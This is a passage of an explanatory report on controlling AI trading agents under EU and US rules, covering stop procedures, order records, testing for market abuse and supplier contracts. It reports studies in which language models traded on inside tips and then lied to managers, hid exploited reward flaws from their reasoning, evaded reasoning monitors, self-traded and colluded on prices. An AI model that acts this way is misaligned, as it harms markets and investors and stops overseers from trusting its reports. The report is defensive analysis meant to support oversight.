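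This duty covers orders the firm has already submitted to a venue. Suppose the example agent's purchase of 5,000 shares is halfway through, and one child order of 208 shares is waiting at the exchange. The kill function cancels that child order. But about 2,500 more shares remain in the execution program, which will send the next 208 within five minutes unless someone also cancels the parent order.

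The agent keeps running too. It may receive a message that its order was cancelled, conclude that something went wrong and place the order again. Five other things can outlast the cancellation:

| What remains | What could happen | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Pending tool calls | An order request already on its way arrives after the cancellation | Reject it at the gateway |
| Scheduled tasks | The scaffold starts the agent again at the next news item or the next morning | Turn off every automatic start |
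| Helper agents | The second agent keeps sending summaries, or acts on an earlier request | Stop it as well, or disconnect it |
| Live credentials | Another copy of the agent can still use the firm's systems | Withdraw the agent's logins and access keys |
| Open positions | The shares already bought can fall in price | Hand them to an employee |

Like an agent, a conventional algorithm can leave behind open positions or a scheduled restart when it is stopped, but it rarely has helpers or a choice of tools. A false note saved before the stop can also mislead the agent after a restart.

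The Commission deals with some of this in Article 14, on business continuity. A firm must have a policy for using its kill function, arrangements that let it shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and other ways of managing its outstanding orders and positions. It must test these arrangements every year. The article does not mention access keys or helper agents, so the firm has to add them to its plan.

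US rules have no direct equivalent of Article 12. The Market Access Rule does not separately require a button that cancels orders already in the market. Many exchanges offer one, and a broker-dealer running an agent would have trouble defending a supervisory system without one.

### Stopping the orders before the model

Blocking an agent's orders can stop its trading faster than switching off its model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. After receiving a stop instruction, the system refuses the job's next request to the model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) attributes the delay to a layer that temporarily stores permissions. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

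In 35 seconds, a malfunctioning trading system could send all 60 messages that the example firm allows per minute. If every message were a child order at the €25,000 limit, the orders would total €1.5 million. The gateway can reject them immediately, whatever the model is doing.

Control Room also stops the models' output if Control Room itself fails. The example firm's gateway should likewise reject the agent's orders whenever it cannot confirm that the agent has permission to trade.

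The firm must be able to do all this without help from its model supplier. ESMA expects outsourcing contracts to give a firm the unconditional ability to suspend or end algorithmic trading without the supplier's consent or intervention. The example firm can meet this expectation even when it cannot reach the supplier, because it owns its gateway and scaffold, but a firm that rents the whole agent as a service may not be able to.

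The model may also become unavailable without warning, for instance because the supplier's servers fail. The execution program would then keep buying shares for up to two hours with no agent to change or cancel the order. The Commission requires continuity plans to cover the loss of an external supplier. The example firm could set the program to pause if the agent does not respond for ten minutes, and let the trader decide whether to finish the order.

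### A stop procedure for the example agent

In an emergency, the example firm would take these steps in order:

1. An authorised person presses a single button. The gateway immediately rejects all new orders under the agent's identifier, including child orders from the execution program.
2. The same button cancels the agent's parent orders in the execution program, then its unexecuted child orders on both venues. If the connection to a venue has failed, staff phone the venue and ask it to cancel them.
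3. Software withdraws the agent's logins and access keys, disconnects the second agent and turns off all scheduled starts.
4. An engineer saves the current session, the notes and any unfinished tool calls, then shuts down the scaffold.
5. The risk function compares the firm's records with both venues' records and works out what the agent holds. Some trades may have completed while the cancellations were on their way.
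6. A trader takes over the positions and agrees with the risk function whether to keep them or sell them gradually.
7. Compliance staff decide whether to inform the venues, the supervisor or anyone else.
8. The designated approver authorises a restart after staff have found the cause, corrected it and restored a clean copy of the notes.

The button should work even if the agent's software has crashed. Selling comes late in the procedure because a hurried sale could disturb the market, and could also worsen the loss if the firm has miscounted its shares. The engineer saves the session before shutting anything down because a restart might erase the only record of what the agent was doing.

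The trader in charge, the independent risk monitor and a designated compliance officer should each be able to press the stop button without asking anyone. The firm needs someone with this authority available whenever the agent can trade, including during lunch and holidays. Software should trigger the first two steps automatically if the agent reaches its daily loss limit. The agent may ask for its own trading to stop, but it should not be able to refuse, delay or reverse a stop.

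Stopping an agent too readily costs fairly little. If the agent gains €250 per order on average, losing a full day of 20 orders costs €5,000. If a malfunction would cost €50,000, the firm benefits from stopping whenever the chance of one exceeds 10%. Managers should tell staff this in advance, because a junior risk monitor may otherwise hesitate to interrupt a profitable agent. Restarting is riskier, so neither the trader nor the developers should be able to do it alone.

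The firm should time the whole procedure in its yearly test. It could start a parent order in a copy of the system, leave a tool call unfinished and schedule another start for a few minutes later. The test passes only if nothing more reaches the simulated venue. Checking only whether the orders disappeared from the screen would miss most of the problems in the table.

### What order records contain

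The EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation requires firms to keep data on all their orders and transactions for five years. A transaction report identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and, in a separate field, the person or algorithm that executed it. For the example firm, these would be the agent and the execution program. Firms must also synchronise their clocks, to within a millisecond for most electronic trading.

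These records let a supervisor reconstruct what happened in the market, including when each child order arrived, what price it got and which algorithm was responsible. But a purchase based on a company's good results looks exactly the same in the records as one based on a false takeover story.

With a conventional algorithm, the firm can fill this gap by running the same code on the same data. That approach is less reliable for an agent, so the firm has to save much more at the time of the decision:

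| Item | Why the firm needs it |
|---|---|
| The full text sent to the model at each step | Contains the instructions, notes and earlier results that the model actually received |
| Copies of the retrieved documents | A web page or news story may later change or disappear |
| Model version and settings | Another version may decide differently |
| Tool requests and results, with times | Show which prices and holdings the agent saw, and how old they were |
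| The model's written reasoning | May reveal a mistake, though it may also leave out the real cause |
| Gateway decisions and employees' approvals | Show which controls worked and who intervened |

The firm should also keep records of the sessions in which the agent decided not to trade. Without them, nobody could tell whether it ignored a warning or sold some shares on bad news but not others.

Storing the records is fairly easy. If the agent runs 50,000 sessions a year, ten for every order, and each takes up three megabytes, the firm would store 150 gigabytes a year, and five years of records would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Getting complete records may be harder. Some suppliers give customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the firm should note in the log whether it holds the original text or a summary.

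US rules have a similar gap. The Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders in US shares and options, records each order from origin to execution or cancellation, but not why an agent placed it. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggested that firms store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used. This suggestion is not a new rule, but a firm that ignores it may be unable to answer an examiner's questions about a strange trade.

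### Reconstructing a decision

Because the agent's answers vary, the firm should rerun the saved session 100 times instead of once. If the agent buys in 90 of those runs, the original purchase was typical of that version. If it buys in only three, the purchase was a rare failure, and the firm may not find the cause by checking the instructions for an obvious mistake.

The firm can then look for the cause by changing one item in the agent's input at a time. If the agent buys in 90 of 100 runs with a note about a takeover and in 8 of 100 without it, the note clearly had a large effect. If two news reports repeat the same false story, removing either one alone may change nothing, so the firm should also try removing both.

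During these reruns, the agent may request a price or document that it did not request the first time, so the log will not contain it. The firm can supply it from historical data, but has to mark that run as different from the original. Reruns also need the original model. Firms keep records for five years, but a supplier may withdraw a model within months, so the firm should rerun the agent soon after an incident instead of waiting for a supervisor to ask.

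### How far to trust written reasoning

The quickest way to explain a trade is to read the reasoning the agent has already written, but that reasoning may omit what influenced the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so even a detailed explanation may leave out something that affected the decision.

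The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a planted flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six set-ups the exploit appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Other measurements give much lower rates, partly because they measure a different fault. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models to compare two things and then reversed the question. A model that answered yes both times, with plausible reasons, had contradicted itself. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, on 0.04%. Since the same Claude model does poorly on one measure and very well on the other, the example firm can't use any single figure from these experiments to determine how often its agent's reasons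 are incomplete.

Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to do the task. Google DeepMind researchers found in 2025 that models had trouble hiding their aims from a monitor when a task was too difficult to do without writing out the steps. An agent may need to write out its steps to calculate how a bid would affect a company's debt, but it can judge a share unfavourably because of the tone of one headline without mentioning the headline.

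Newer models may not solve this problem, since GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors that read its reasoning in some tests. Developers can also make the reasoning text less reliable by accident, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out the parts that look bad. A trading firm faces a milder version of this risk if it keeps rewriting the agent's instructions until the explanations satisfy its compliance staff.

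The agent's written explanations are still worth keeping and monitoring. If the agent writes that it is buying because of a takeover bid for a company with a similar name, an employee can spot the mistake immediately. A suspicious explanation is good grounds for stopping an order, but nobody should clear an alert based on the agent's explanation alone, because a plausible explanation is only weak evidence that the order is sound.

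A supervisor who asks why the agent bought a share should therefore get the results of the reruns along with the text. For the mistaken takeover purchases, the firm might write:

> The agent cited a takeover bid in its reasoning. We ran the saved session 100 times, and the agent bought the share in 90 runs. When we removed one incorrect note, it bought the share in eight runs. We conclude that the note was the main cause of the purchase. We do not know why the agent confused two companies when it wrote the note.

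This answer partly provides the explanation that ESMA expects, because it identifies the information that changed the decision and gives the supervisor figures to check. It does not explain how the model works internally, and the firm should not use the agent's own account to suggest otherwise.

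## Checking an agent for market abuse

A firm that can explain exactly why its agent bought a share may still have broken the law by buying it. If the takeover in the agent's notes were real and only the two companies and their advisers knew about it, the purchase would be insider dealing, which means trading on important information that isn't public. The other main kind of market abuse is manipulation, such as placing orders that mislead other investors about demand for a share.

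### What firms must look for

Article 13 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to run automated surveillance of all their trading, including their clients' trading, for signs of manipulation. The system must cover every order the firm submits and be able to replay past orders. It must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of the next trading day if the process is partly manual. Staff pass suspicious cases to the compliance function, which may have to report them to the venue or the supervisor. Each year the firm must check whether the system raises too many false alerts or misses too much abuse.

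Article 13 mentions only manipulation. Under the EU Market Abuse Regulation, firms that professionally arrange or execute trades must also have systems for reporting suspected insider dealing and attempts at either kind of abuse. The European Commission (2016) sets out the detailed reporting rules. In the US, FINRA's Rule 3110 requires firms to review their trades for both manipulation and insider dealing.

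The FCA found in its 2025 review that firms decide what their surveillance should cover by writing a market abuse risk assessment. An assessment written before the firm had the agent probably covers misleading orders, but not a program that reads a confidential message and trades on it. RTS 6 requires a firm to adapt its surveillance when its strategy changes, so the example firm should update its assessment before releasing the agent.

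### Intent and effect

EU and US law differ most when nobody meant to do anything wrong.

| Conduct | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading orders or trades | The effect is enough: a false signal or an artificial price, or the likelihood of one | Usually intent to deceive or to induce others to trade; recklessness is sometimes enough |
| Spoofing (placing orders in order to cancel them) | The same test of effect | In futures, intent to cancel the order before it executes |
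| Insider dealing | Having inside information and using it; the law presumes use | Awareness of the information, a breach of duty, and intent or recklessness |
| Collusion between competitors | An agreement or concerted practice | An agreement |

If the example agent misled other traders by repeatedly placing and cancelling large orders, an EU supervisor could treat this as manipulation by the firm without finding anyone who had planned it. Intent would still matter for criminal charges. US authorities would look for a person who intended the conduct or recklessly ignored it, such as a manager who kept the agent running after several alerts. If they found no such person, they would have an easier case against the firm for poor supervision.

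The rules on insider dealing are harder to apply to an agent. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, a firm can defend a trade by showing that its internal barriers kept inside information from the "natural person" who made the decision and from anyone who influenced it. If the agent had read inside information that no employee had seen, the firm could argue that no human had the information. A supervisor would probably reply that the barriers had failed, since they let the information reach the system that decides the firm's trades.

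### The insider-trading experiment

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether a language model would trade on inside information and hide it. They told GPT-4 to act as Alpha, an AI investment manager at an invented firm, and pressured it to perform. A simulated colleague sent it a tip about a merger that was not yet public. GPT-4 could trade in a simulated market and afterwards had to report to its manager. It bought the shares and left the tip out of its report, although nobody had told it to lie.

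*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports that GPT-4's rate of insider trading changed substantially with its instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging such trades. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenario on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. They varied the instructions and the pressure, and ran each combination 100 times. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. They gave a false reason for about 91% of those trades, and nearly always stuck to it when the manager asked directly. In 1,000 runs, that would be about 354 insider trades, 321 false reports and 310 false denials.

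Teams of agents did worse than single agents. When one agent gathered information, a second recommended a trade and a third decided, the share of runs with an insider trade rose to 68.2%. If the scenario also threatened the organisation's survival, it reached 95.6%, compared with 41.5% for single agents. Under that threat, teams instructed to behave ethically still traded and kept up the deception in 80% of runs. The example agent receives summaries from a second agent, so the firm should test the two together.

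Onyame and colleagues also trained the models on examples of honesty unrelated to trading. With their full method, persistent deception fell from 31% to 6% of runs for single agents and from 62% to 15% for teams. The example firm can't retrain its supplier's model, but it can ask the supplier for results from similar tests.

Shkolnikov used two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, to investigate why a model conceals a tip. He measured how strongly each model favoured denying that it had received one. When the manager did not already know about the tip, this preference was 33 percentage points stronger for Gemma and 13 points stronger for Qwen, so the chance of misleading the manager affected the answer. The effect also depended heavily on how the question was worded. For Gemma, it was 59 points with positively worded questions and 8 points with negatively worded ones.

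He argues that even this doesn't prove that a model has a deceptive aim of its own, because the prompt supplies the role, the goal and the temptation. That may matter to a US court looking for intent, though it would look for intent in people rather than in the model. It matters less to a firm deciding whether to release an agent, since the trade would be just as illegal if the model were only playing a role.

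None of these experiments covered the strongest commercial models of late 2026. Those models may behave much better, but a firm can't assume so without testing its own agent.

### Ordinary tasks and improper requests

An agent can also trigger a manipulation alert while doing a legitimate task. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two such tasks in a simulated market. Neither model triggered an alert when buying a fixed quantity. When the task was to quote both buying and selling prices, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions and Haiku in 3 of 240.

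Self-trades can make a market look busier than it is. The models had simply placed new orders that matched their own older ones. FINRA generally accepts unintentional self-trades as genuine, but requires firms to have procedures for preventing a pattern of them from one algorithm or related algorithms. The example agent could easily trade with itself if it switched to selling an hour into a two-hour purchase, because its sell order could match its own remaining buy order.

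A one-sentence reminder about conduct cut Sonnet's self-trading to 2 of 30 sessions. An order check that rejected self-trading orders cut it to zero. Together with other limits, the check also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%. Nandi and colleagues point out that the absence of alerts after adding the check is little evidence of how the agent behaves, because the check makes that kind of alert impossible. A firm that wants to know how its agent behaves has to count the orders the agent attempted, including those the check rejected.

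Sonnet also refused all 240 requests to design a spoofing strategy. The refusals are reassuring about explicit requests to break the rules, but a trading system pursuing profit may start manipulating the market without being asked. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a trader that learned by trial and error, with profit as its only goal, discovered spoofing by itself.

Other traders may also ask an agent to help them manipulate prices. *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) describes a simulation based on a lawsuit over silver price manipulation. The small model Gemma 3 12B traded silver for one bank, and a trader at another bank asked it to help push the price down. It traded in the requested direction after 5% of neutral requests, 25% of requests that stressed a shared loss, and 33% of requests that also made the agent responsible for preventing the loss.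 Only the wording of the requests differed between the groups, but a trade in the requested direction doesn't prove that the agent meant to collude.

Pressure from the agent's own managers, by contrast, raised trading volume by 10 to 19 times without increasing cooperation with the other bank. The example firm should therefore test pressure from managers and requests from outsiders separately. Its agent can't exchange messages with outsiders, which removes the most obvious route for such requests.

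### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Traders can also harm a market by competing less. In a simple version of a standard economic model, two traders know that a share is worth v more than its current price. They order x₁ and x₂ shares, and each share ordered raises the price by λ. The first trader's profit is:

x₁ × (v − λ(x₁ + x₂))

If each trader maximises its own profit, both order v/(3λ) shares and earn v²/(9λ). If both order only v/(4λ), the price rises less and each earns v²/(8λ), one-eighth more. But either could then gain a further eighth by raising its own order by half. The arrangement lasts only if the traders expect to be punished for doing this, or never do it for some other reason.

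In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied a more complex version of this market. Their traders were programs that used Q-learning, a simple method of trying different actions and recording how well each one works. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have by competing.

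The programs learned to hold back from aggressive trading in two ways. When there was little random trading and many other investors ignored new information, the programs learned to respond to an unusual price move with a spell of aggressive trading, which made it costly for any of them to stop holding back. When random trading was heavy, they could not use this threat. Instead, an aggressive order sometimes lost a lot of money by chance, and the program then stopped trying such orders, so it never learned that they were profitable on average. In both cases the market became less liquid and prices reflected less information.

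These results don't transfer directly to the example agent. The programs needed at least 20 million rounds to settle on a strategy, which would take the example agent 4,000 years at 5,000 decisions a year. Its model also doesn't learn from its trades, except through notes.

*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), presented at the European Central Bank's annual forum, summarises a follow-up experiment in which programs that could plan ahead pushed a rising price above the share's true value and then sold to traders who were following the trend. Goldstein argues that regulators may need a new approach, because they have traditionally looked for communication or intent. He also thinks such experiments should predict real behaviour well, since algorithms have no information about whether they are in a laboratory. That is reasonable for Q-learning, but language models can sometimes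 detect that they are being tested.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement and the programs made no agreement. He has a point legally, since it would be hard to punish the programs' owners. But other investors get worse prices whether or not there was an agreement.

Language models have produced similar outcomes when setting prices for goods. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses work by Fish and colleagues, whose pricing agents kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. High prices alone can't show whether the agents were deterring each other from cutting prices.

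In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether trading agents punish a rival for competing harder. They copied a running simulation, forced one agent in the copy to compete harder for one round, and compared its rival's behavior in the copy and the original. No language-model trader punished the change unless instructed to. Some had seemed to cooperate only because they sent orders of about the same size regardless of market depth. GPT-5.5 traded close to the competitive level.

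In a pricing game, GPT-5.2 matched a rival's 10% price cut almost exactly, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Other models sometimes wrote about price wars but never started one, so an agent's written threats aren't proof of collusion.

Training can make a model more likely to collude. When Tran and Yu trained a small model against a rival that kept undercutting it, the model learned to copy the rival's last price. Two copies of the trained model then earned cartel-like profits together, and in four of nine training runs they also made a 10% price cut unprofitable. A firm that trains its agent on trading profits therefore needs to test for collusion more thoroughly than one that rents a general-purpose model.

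### When many firms use the same model

Two firms that rent the same model may buy the same share at the same time without either agent reacting to the other. To distinguish this from collusion, a tester can force one agent to trade differently. If the other agent trades as before, the two are making the same decision independently. Changing how the agents learn might stop collusion, but identical decisions would continue until the firms used different models, instructions or information.

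Using different models may not always prevent collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar pricing agents that valued future profits kept prices high, and differences between the agents generally weakened this effect. But a model with 14 billion parameters and one with 32 billion still kept prices high together, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

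The evidence on herding, in which traders follow each other or move together, is mixed. In 2025, the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated classic herding experiments with language models and found that the models relied more on their own information than people do, which could mean fewer bubbles. However, when instructed to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd more often where that was the profitable choice. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also found fewer booms and crashes among models than among people, with prices usually close to the asset's underlying value.

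But the models' final results in that experiment were more alike than people's. Models that ignore the crowd may still move together because they reach the same conclusion independently. Prices then adjust faster if the conclusion is right, but there are fewer traders on the other side to correct it if it is wrong. On market design, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a market can cope with many foolish traders if their mistakes are independent, but perhaps not if they share a model and its errors.

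*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that its simulated markets approached the competitive price less reliably than markets of people. It also found large differences between model families, so the risk of herding depends heavily on how many firms choose the same supplier.

Suppose that 50 firms each run a copy of the example agent, and that each copy buys or sells €250,000 of one share after a news report, with equal probability. If n is the number of agents and ρ the correlation between their decisions, the typical size of their combined net order is:

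€250,000 × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

This is about €1.8 million if the agents decide independently, about €8.9 million if their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, and €12.5 million if they all decide alike. Each order is still within its firm's limits.

Each firm could test its agent perfectly and sign a truthful certificate without noticing this, because its simulator doesn't include the other 49 agents. The venue receives a certificate from each member, but these don't have to name the underlying model. Afterwards, the trading might look like organised manipulation. Wang and Saxena note that agents reading the same feed could together distort trading volume or move a closing price, even though every order would be genuine. A firm's surveillance would see only its own €250,000 order, with an apparently good reason for it.

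### A conduct test for the example agent

The example firm can at least test how its own agent behaves when it could profit from market abuse. It would need 300 invented events, each in two versions, one with an inside tip and one with a harmless item of similar length in its place. Half of the events take place in a thin market, where a €250,000 order is a large part of the day's trading. In half of the thin-market events and half of the others, management sends a message that the desk will close unless it makes another €50,000 by Friday.

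The agent's permissions leave few ways for inside information to reach it, but an employee could approve a note that contains some, or a draft announcement could reach the company news feed too early. The test should deliver tips in both of these ways. Some tips should be labelled confidential, while others should arrive unlabelled, as they might from a careless colleague, so that the agent has to work out that they are confidential.

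After reading a tip, the agent should stop trading in the affected shares and raise an alert. Its current permissions let it alert only the trading desk, and that would spread the information to people who must not have it. The firm should add an address in the compliance function before the test. The agent also shouldn't cancel an order it has already placed, because under EU law this can count as using inside information. Compliance staff should decide what happens to that order.

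The firm should run the test twice. In the first run, the order gateway records improper orders without blocking them, so the firm can see what the agent tries to do. The gateway then works normally in the second run, to show what would reach the market. Afterwards, a tester asks the agent why it acted as it did, wording the question several ways.

| Part of the test | What counts as failure | What surveillance would see in live trading |
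|---|---|---|
| Inside tip | Any order, change or cancellation in the affected shares; passing the tip to anyone except compliance; hiding it when asked | A purchase of normal size that looks suspicious only after the announcement |
| Thin market | Placing orders to mislead others; trading with itself; buying near the close to raise the price | Alerts for cancelled orders, self-trades or closing prices, unless the gateway blocked the orders |
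| Profit target | More improper attempts than without the target | Higher turnover, perhaps with no alert |
| Two copies of the agent | One copy punishes the other for competing harder | Nothing unusual, if the copies belong to different firms |

For the last part, the firm can borrow Tran and Yu's method and run it on a separate set of sessions.

Across the 300 events, the agent might buy a share 60 times without a tip and 60 times with one. The firm should count all 60 purchases made after a tip as failures, even though the tip made no visible difference, because EU law presumes that a trader who has inside information uses it.

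One purchase after a tip should be enough to stop the release. An insider trade can break the law at any size, so limits can't contain it as they can an order of the wrong size. The firm should find the cause, correct it and repeat the test with new events. If the agent passes all 300, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, an agent that receives three real tips a year would make about one insider trade every 33 years, if the real tips resemble the invented ones.

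The harmless versions show whether the agent is too cautious. If it reports 30 of the 300 as possible inside information, compliance staff could expect about two false alerts on a day when it makes 20 decisions.

### What surveillance would find afterwards

Suppose the agent passes the test but still acts on a tip in live trading. It buys €250,000 of a share on Tuesday, and on Thursday a takeover bid raises the price by 30%, for a gain of €75,000. The purchase would probably not appear in Wednesday morning's alerts, because its size, price and timing were normal. The firm can catch it only by looking back after the announcement for suspiciously well-timed trades.

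The example agent makes many innocent trades of this kind. It places an average of one order every two days in each of its 40 shares. If each company publishes important news four times a year, about 400 of the agent's orders will fall in the five trading days before an announcement, and around half will turn out to be on the profitable side. Checking 200 orders a year would take a lot of time, but if the firm looks only at the 10% of announcements that move prices most, it has about 20 orders to check.

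The order records don't show which of these purchases followed a tip, so an investigator has to check the saved session for what the agent had read, including its notes. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute, because the models in the insider-trading experiments often hid the tip. If the investigator finds reasonable grounds for suspicion, the firm must report the trade to its supervisor without waiting for proof of intent.

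Surveillance should also include orders that the gateway blocked. Article 13 covers orders that a firm submits, so a system that only meets its requirements could miss an agent that tries to trade with itself every day. The EU ban on market abuse also covers attempts, and a series of blocked orders may be the firm's only warning before the agent tries something the gateway doesn't check.

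## Dividing responsibility among firm, model supplier and customer

If the example agent trades on inside information, the supervisor will want an explanation from the investment firm, even though another company trained the model. The firm chose the model, wrote the instructions and set the order limits. Since May 2026, ordinary US investors have been able to connect their own agents to accounts at a large broker. That broker neither chooses the model nor writes the instructions, so it is much harder to tell who is responsible for a bad trade.

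### The firm and its model supplier

Article 4 of RTS 6 makes firms fully responsible for the trading software they buy and requires them to have enough documentation about it to carry out their duties. The same rules apply to outsourced software, so they cover a rented model whether renting counts as outsourcing or buying.

If only one of the two companies is an investment firm, ESMA holds that one responsible. Model companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are not investment firms, so the example firm can't share regulatory responsibility with its supplier. FINRA likewise holds US brokers responsible for work they outsource.

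The firm can still use its contract to get help from the supplier. ESMA expects the contract to set out who does the testing, monitoring and record-keeping, and to give the firm access to the supplier's data, test documents and records. The example firm's gateway already lets it suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

If a firm can't meet a technical requirement by itself, ESMA accepts a contract in which the supplier commits to keeping the system and its algorithms compliant. A vendor of execution algorithms can reasonably promise this because it knows what its product is for, but a model company doesn't know what each customer will build, so it could hardly promise that the example agent complies with RTS 6. Even with such a promise, the firm would still be responsible to its supervisor and would have at best a claim for damages against the supplier.

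ESMA expects a firm that rents a complete trading agent to help set the agent's order limits, so that they reflect the firm's own appetite for risk. If the vendor caps every customer's orders at €5 million, the example firm still needs its own limit of €500,000. A firm that outsources its whole risk management function must keep someone in-house who contributes to the limits.

### What a model company offers

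Vendors of trading software sell to firms that must all meet the same rules, so they have a commercial reason to supply what supervisors expect. General-purpose model companies sell mostly to customers who don't trade, and their standard terms suit those customers.

| What the firm needs | What a model company typically offers | What the firm can do about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Fixed versions, with notice before it withdraws one | Negotiate a longer period; check daily for unannounced changes |
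| Documentation | A published report on the model's abilities and safety tests | Test the model with its own instructions and tools |
| Audit | Reports from independent security auditors | Negotiate inspection rights, perhaps jointly with other customers |
| Power to suspend trading | The customer can stop sending requests | Reject the agent's orders at the gateway |
| Continuity | A target for how often the service is available | Keep a second model approved |

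A firm can lose money if the supplier's notice period is shorter than the time it needs to replace a model. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give customers at least 60 days' notice before withdrawing a public model. That is about 42 trading days, but the example firm needs 75 for the shadow run and pilot of a replacement. If it started on the day of the notice, it would have to stop the agent for about 33 trading days and miss about 660 orders. At an average gain of €250 per order, that would cost €165,000.

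Keeping a second supplier's model approved would avoid most of this loss. If that model also changed three times a year, testing it would take about 225 hours of staff time, plus the cost of running it. This is probably cheaper than a single forced stop, though a firm that expects its supplier to keep old versions available for years may decide it doesn't need a second model.

The firm is unlikely to recover such losses from the supplier. Standard terms for business software often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. They also include a warning that a model's answers may be wrong, so the firm would have trouble showing that a bad answer broke the contract.

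An open-weight model would solve some of these problems. A firm that downloads one and runs it on its own computers can keep the same version for as long as it likes and rerun a decision years later. But the firm alone would then be responsible for keeping the system available and secure. It also couldn't use models that developers offer only as a hosted service.

### What EU law adds to the contract

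DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience, gives the firm better grounds for asking for more. It lists terms that a financial firm's contracts with technology suppliers must contain, including service levels, help during incidents and minimum notice periods for ending the contract. If the service supports a "critical or important" function, the contract must also include:

- notice of any development that could materially affect the service
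- rights of access, inspection and audit for the firm and its supervisor
- an exit plan with an adequate transition period

The example firm could reasonably argue that an adequate period is at least the 75 trading days it needs to approve a replacement.

A function is critical or important if its failure would materially harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with financial law. An agent trading €5 million a day might not qualify at a large bank with hundreds of algorithms, but it probably would at a small firm that earns most of its income from the agent. A defective model could also lead a firm to break the trading rules, so it seems safer to assume the agent qualifies.

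DORA requires the firm, not the supplier, to obtain these terms, so if a supplier refuses inspections and the firm signs anyway, the firm is in breach. A small firm has little bargaining power, but DORA lets several firms share an audit. Inspectors would learn little about why a model selects one share over another, but they could check whether the supplier leaves a fixed version unchanged. Without an inspection, a firm can only infer this from the model's answers.

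EU authorities also directly oversee technology suppliers on which many financial firms depend. Their first list of these critical suppliers, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a firm rented an Anthropic model through Amazon's cloud, this oversight would therefore have covered Amazon but not Anthropic. The authorities can inspect a critical supplier, make recommendations and impose penalties if it does not cooperate. They focus on the security and availability of services, so even if they added a model company to the list, they would not necessarily check how its models trade.

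### A customer's own agent at Robinhood

On 27 May 2026, the US retail broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect outside agents to its trading system. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets agents call other companies' tools. The customer adds a web link in a service such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok and logs in to Robinhood, then opens a separate account and deposits the money the agent may use.

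The agent can trade only in a separate account, but according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, it can read the holdings, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. The separate account therefore limits how much money a misled agent can lose, but does little to protect the customer's information.

Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. The agent can also show the customer an order before placing it. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools, including one that simulates an order and returns warnings and another that places the order. An agent with permission to act alone could presumably skip the simulation. Even if it runs the simulation, the warning goes to the agent rather than a person, so the warning isn't a proper soft block.

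In its disclaimer, Robinhood says that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents and that the customer bears all the risk. In the same announcement, it promises that if a trade looks wrong, support staff can review what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. The two statements are compatible, since reviewing a complaint is not supervision. But a broker with such records will find it harder to argue later that it could not have known about a problem.

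Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, according to The Information. Finder, a financial comparison site, gives later figures of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion in trades. In late October, Robinhood's chief executive told investors that the accounts held more than $250 million (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). That suggests an average of roughly $1,250 per customer and is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that customers keep at Robinhood.

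Some customers appear to use the accounts mainly for research, while others set agents to compete with each other. Robinhood (2026) reported in September that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. The figure counts tool uses, not trades, and eight of the ten tools on Robinhood's published list only look something up or simulate an order.

At first, the agents could trade only shares. Finder reports that they can now also trade options and crypto, though they can't place complex options orders. Webull, another US broker, lets customers' agents trade futures and event contracts as well. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) lists eToro, Public and Coinbase as other firms that let users connect agents, although Finder describes Public as keeping its AI inside its own app.

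### When the broker supplies the agent

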